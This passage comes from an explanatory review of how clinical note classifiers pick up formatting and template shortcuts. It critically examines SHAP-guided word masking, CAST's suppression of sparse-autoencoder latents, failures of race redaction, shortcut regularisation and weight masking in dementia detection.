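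The mask symbol itself may explain part of the result. The masked words were presumably more common in the notes of patients about to go home, so the symbol would have been a good predictor of discharge during retraining. The test notes contain no mask symbols, so a model that relied on them would predict fewer discharges, as the retrained model did. The researchers acknowledge that the symbol could become a signal, and that they didn't compare their method with masking random words. Testing the retrained model on masked notes as well would have helped to settle the question.

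The prepared list is a bigger limitation. The method could mask only words that somebody had already thought to list, so an unexpected artefact, such as a surgeon's initials or a line of dashes, would stay in the notes however high its SHAP score. A developer who read the full SHAP ranking might still discover it. The list does protect words like "pain" from deletion.

Masking would not fix how the researchers selected the notes. For patients who went home the next day, they kept only notes from the day of surgery. For everyone else, they dropped notes written on or after the day before discharge. A patient who left on day five could therefore have notes from days zero to three, and a phrase such as "postoperative day 2" would reveal that the stay was long. Nobody could apply this rule on the day of surgery, because the discharge date is not yet known. The paper also describes its input as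 notes from the day of surgery, which would avoid the problem, but its rule for longer stays doesn't impose that limit.

The companion paper reports a larger effect of masking. It trained four kinds of classifier on structured data and word counts from the notes. Before the SHAP-guided masking, the best classifier found 82% of next-day discharges. Afterwards, three of the four predicted no next-day discharges at the usual 50% threshold, although their AUROCs were still around 0.9. These models still ranked patients well, so a lower threshold could have made them usable again.

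The paper also reports that Brier scores fell to between 0.02 and 0.03, but these can't be compared with the earlier ones. A classifier that never predicted discharge was right about 96% of the time, so only about 4% of those patients can have gone home the next day, compared with 22% before masking. Predicting a 4% probability for every patient would give a Brier score of about 0.04, while predicting 22% for every patient before masking would have given 0.17.

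Developers might do better on this task without the notes. A model that used only structured data reached an AUROC of 0.95, higher than BioClinicalBERT with or without masking. It relied mainly on procedure codes and demographics, so developers would first have to check that the procedure codes are recorded by the day of surgery.

### Subtracting artefacts inside the model

Masking works on words, but a model may represent a template in a way that doesn't correspond to any particular word. Mu and Chen therefore intervene inside the model with a method called CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning), published in August 2026. They used it to predict death within 30 days of leaving hospital from 49,832 MIMIC-IV discharge notes, about 1,830 of which belonged to patients who died.

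After each layer of a language model, every token has a list of several hundred numbers, *h*, which represents the token in its context. A single number in this list usually has no clear meaning. Mu and Chen trained a sparse autoencoder on 200,000 MIMIC notes to rewrite the list in terms of 8,192 latents, of which only 64 are active for any one token. Each latent *j* has a strength *zⱼ* and a fixed direction *wⱼ*, which is itself a list of numbers as long as *h*. Adding up strength times direction over the active latents should approximately rebuild *h*, and training minimises

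(squared difference between *h* and its reconstruction) + λ × (penalty for using many latents)

where λ sets the importance of the penalty.

To interpret each latent, Mu and Chen then gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the ten passages that activated the latent most strongly. Gemini described the latent, assigned it to one of seven categories and judged whether it was related to mortality. Mu and Chen ran this procedure three times, and marked a latent for suppression only if it was classified in all three runs as a formatting or de-identification artefact unrelated to mortality. About half of the latents classified as artefacts in at least one run met this criterion.

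CAST then subtracts the marked latents from every token:

corrected *h* = *h* − sum over artefact latents of *zⱼ* × *wⱼ*

If an artefact latent has a strength of 0.5 and a direction of (1.0, 0.4), a token with *h* = (2.0, 1.0) becomes (1.5, 0.8). The layers up to this point stay fixed, and the remaining layers learn to predict death from the corrected numbers. CAST subtracts only the artefact latents, so anything the autoencoder failed to capture passes through unchanged. This preserves clinical information, but also any remaining trace of a template.

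To show what the finished model uses, Mu and Chen score the latents for each note:

score of latent *j* = sum over tokens of *zⱼ* × (*g* · *wⱼ*)

Here *g* is the gradient of the log-odds of death with respect to the token's corrected numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. This is gradient times input, applied to latents instead of tokens. It estimates how much the log-odds would fall if the latent were removed. On 30 notes, the estimates ranked the latents almost exactly as actually removing them did (correlation 0.976), but the sizes of the estimates were off by 38% on average.

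### Results of CAST

Mu and Chen compared CAST with plain fine-tuning, which trains the same layers without the subtraction, and with deleting visible artefacts from the text before training. They used two encoders, intervened at two layers and tried several kinds of autoencoder. TopK keeps the 64 strongest latents, and Matryoshka arranges them in nested groups from general to specific. The table gives the AUROCs.

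| Encoder and layer | Plain fine-tuning | Input removal | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, deleting artefacts from the text achieved nearly 90% of CAST's improvement over plain fine-tuning. Mu and Chen report no significance test between the two. In the other three rows, deleting artefacts did worse than plain fine-tuning, so CAST was more consistent. But CAST also did worse than plain fine-tuning in three of the eight comparisons, all with Clinical-Longformer.

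All of these figures come from a single random seed. Mu and Chen resampled the test notes to estimate uncertainty, and four of the five improvements in AUROC were statistically significant. None of the improvements in the area under the precision-recall curve, which concentrates on the rare patients who die, was significant. Resampling the test notes also doesn't measure how much the results would change if Mu and Chen retrained the models.

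CAST improved the Brier score in seven of the eight comparisons, in one case from 0.082 to 0.051. But since only 3.6% of the test patients died, predicting a 3.6% risk for every patient would score 0.035, better than any of the models. Training had counted each death about 27 times as heavily as a survival to compensate for the rarity of deaths, and this inflates the predicted risks. CAST seems to have reduced this inflation, which ordinary rescaling could also do.

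It is also odd that removing artefacts raised the AUROC, because the test notes came from the same hospital as the training notes. A genuine shortcut would still have worked there, and suppressing it should have worsened performance, as deleting the prefix does in the two-feature model. More likely, plain fine-tuning had fitted chance patterns in the formatting, which is easy with so few deaths. Mu and Chen's ablation fits this explanation, since blocking artefact latents improved the predictions, while blocking the same number of mortality-related latents made them worse. Less overfitting is a benefit, but it doesn't show that CAST would help a model handle another hospital's templates.

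Mu and Chen also tested the models on 42,548 MIMIC-III notes, where CAST beat plain fine-tuning in the same five of eight comparisons. These notes use different templates and mostly date from earlier years, but they come from the same Boston hospital, and 120,000 of the notes used to train the autoencoder were from MIMIC-III. The two databases also overlap between 2008 and 2012, so some test patients may have been in the training data. Mu and Chen acknowledge that this isn't a test of distribution shift and call for evaluation at other institutions.

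### The soft abdomen and other surviving phrases

The latent scores were meant to show that the finished model relies on medical content. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, Mu and Chen's main list of latents that raise the predicted risk of death begins with palliative care (+0.18) and an exacerbation of COPD, a chronic lung disease (+0.15). The longer list in their appendix begins with a latent that the main list omits, which scores +0.21 and responds to a soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds, as in "abd : soft , nt , nd" ("nt" means non-tender and "nd" means non-distended).

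A soft abdomen is a reassuring finding, so it shouldn't raise the risk of death. Doctors often record it in a standard line of the physical examination, and the latent may be detecting that line. Teams that use this wording may treat sicker patients, or the line may be more common in notes with a long examination section. The latent could also be correcting for something else in the note, like the device code in the thermometer example. A researcher could test this by replacing the phrase with "abdomen benign", which means much the same, and checking whether the predictions change.

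The labelling missed this because Gemini labelled the latent as clinical based on medical words, and even matched it to R19.1, the code for abnormal bowel sounds. The instructions may have encouraged such matches, since they required five medical search terms for every latent, including those that detect formatting. Gemini also applied the mortality-related label broadly, giving it to 79% of the latents in this autoencoder. Any latent with that label was exempt from suppression.

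The COPD latent is doubtful too. Its passage in the appendix reads "temp > 101.5, worsening pain", followed by "drainage". That looks like standard advice on when to call the doctor after an operation, and has nothing to do with the lungs. The appendix describes the latent more cautiously as worsening symptoms, but the main list presents it as COPD, and a doctor who read only that list would find that label convincing.

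Another latent, which lowers the predicted risk, responds to the heading "major surgical or invasive procedure". Gemini labelled it clinical. That may be right, because ClinicalBERT uses the text on both sides of a token, so the latent could reflect whether "none" follows the heading. The strongest protective latents respond to "activity status: ambulatory - independent", which is also a template field but contains an excellent sign of recovery.

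Some of the suppressed latents probably made little difference to the main results. Several respond to MIMIC-III's bracketed placeholders, which MIMIC-IV notes don't use. Others respond to line breaks, semicolons and the boundaries between sections of a note.

### When the model can infer what is missing

The AuditBERT-Discharge paper illustrates its masking with the sentence "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", in which only "tomorrow" is masked. "Likely home" remains, and a language model trained to fill in missing words can easily predict the masked word. The researchers accept that their method weakens such leaks but does not eliminate them.

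In the two-feature model, partly removing an artefact can lower accuracy at the original hospital without raising it elsewhere. Suppose developers delete the prefix, but the note's template still reveals it 90% of the time, regardless of the diagnosis. A guess based on the template then agrees with the diagnosis in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of the training records. The clinical finding agrees in only 80%, so the retrained model follows the template whenever the two disagree. Its accuracy falls from 95% to 86% at the original hospital and stays at 50% at a hospital where templates are unrelated to the disease. Deletion helps only when the template reveals the prefix less than about 83% of the time, because the finding is then the better predictor.

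Real notes contain many substitutes for a deleted word. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed all explicit mentions of race from the nursing notes of Black and White patients at two hospitals, then trained models to predict race from the remaining text. Race is an attribute of the patient, not an artefact, but the experiment tests whether deleting words removes the information they carry.

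| Notes | AUROC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| New York hospital, explicit terms removed | 0.78 |
| Boston hospital (MIMIC-III), explicit terms removed | 0.83 |
| the same, also without common words about skin | 0.76 |
| the same, also without the 25 most predictive words for each race | 0.73 |

The remaining clues included illnesses, family members and descriptions of the patient's behaviour. When 42 physicians each read ten of the redacted notes, they identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and called most of their answers complete guesses. A human reviewer would therefore be unlikely to notice that the redaction had failed.

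Adam and colleagues also simulated a treatment that eligible Black patients received less often than eligible White patients, and trained a model to recommend it from the redacted notes. When the gap in the training data was 30 percentage points, the gap in the model's recommendations was nearly 10 points. Redaction may have reduced the bias, but the simulation didn't include a model trained on unredacted notes, so it doesn't show by how much.

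*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) found similar traces in summaries written by language models. A simple word-based classifier could predict patients' demographics better than chance, although explicit mentions of race were rare.

### When removal takes out real information

*Calibrated?* (2026), which studies how mentions of a patient's religion or sexual orientation affect medical question answering, argues against simply deleting them, both because of the problem of inference and because they are often relevant to the patient's care. Many format tokens are also relevant to care. One of the latents that CAST suppresses responds to tick boxes such as "( x ) yes - no", where the brackets are formatting but the position of the x answers a question about the patient. In AuditBERT-Discharge, some of the masked words may have described legitimate plans, made before the operation for a patient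 expected to recover quickly.

Developers can avoid some of this damage by checking whether the model uses a suspected artefact before removing it. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied their method to a sentiment classifier, they found no surface pattern that the classifier relied on, and removing the suspected patterns anyway didn't help.

A more automatic approach is *regularisation*, which penalises large weights during training in the hope that the model will drop the shortcut. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) shows that it can instead make the model rely on the shortcut. Suppose a patient's risk is the sum of two findings, and an artefact happens to equal this sum in the training data. A model makes the same predictions on this data whether it gives each finding a weight of 1 or gives only the artefact a weight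 of 1. The common L1 penalty adds up the absolute weights, so it is 2 for the findings and 1 for the artefact, and training therefore puts the weight on the artefact. The L2 penalty, which adds up the squared weights, spreads the weight over all three, so it weakens the findings along with the artefact.

Hong and colleagues also planted ten shortcuts in MIMIC-IV records and trained models to predict the length of an intensive care stay. The shortcuts correlated closely with the outcome in training, and the penalties did not remove them easily. Across their datasets, weak penalties left the shortcuts in place, while very strong ones also left the model unable to predict the outcome. The most successful method in their artificial data penalised each input according to its estimated causal effect. It worked because the researchers had specified in advance that the shortcut had almost no causal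 effect. A hospital would have to establish this before using the method.

Removing weights from a trained model has a similar drawback. Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, tried to stop a dementia classifier from using the speaker's gender. They trained one copy of BERT to predict dementia and another to predict gender, then looked for the weights that changed most in both. Setting those weights to zero in the dementia classifier should remove what it had learned about gender.

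In one experiment with descriptions of the cookie-theft picture, dementia was five times as common among men as among women in the training data, and the reverse was true in the test data. The original classifier's false positive rates for men and women differed by 23 percentage points. With 10% masking, the difference fell to 3 points, while the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.83 to 0.80. The smaller difference justifies the slight loss in performance, although Sheng and colleagues picked this example from a range of masking levels and had to reuse many transcripts to create the imbalance.

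They conclude that the weights for gender and dementia are entangled. The effect of removing weights also depends on which layer they come from. The classifier still performed well when they removed gender-related weights from the upper layers, but removing even a small fraction from the layer that converts tokens into numbers changed its performance drastically.
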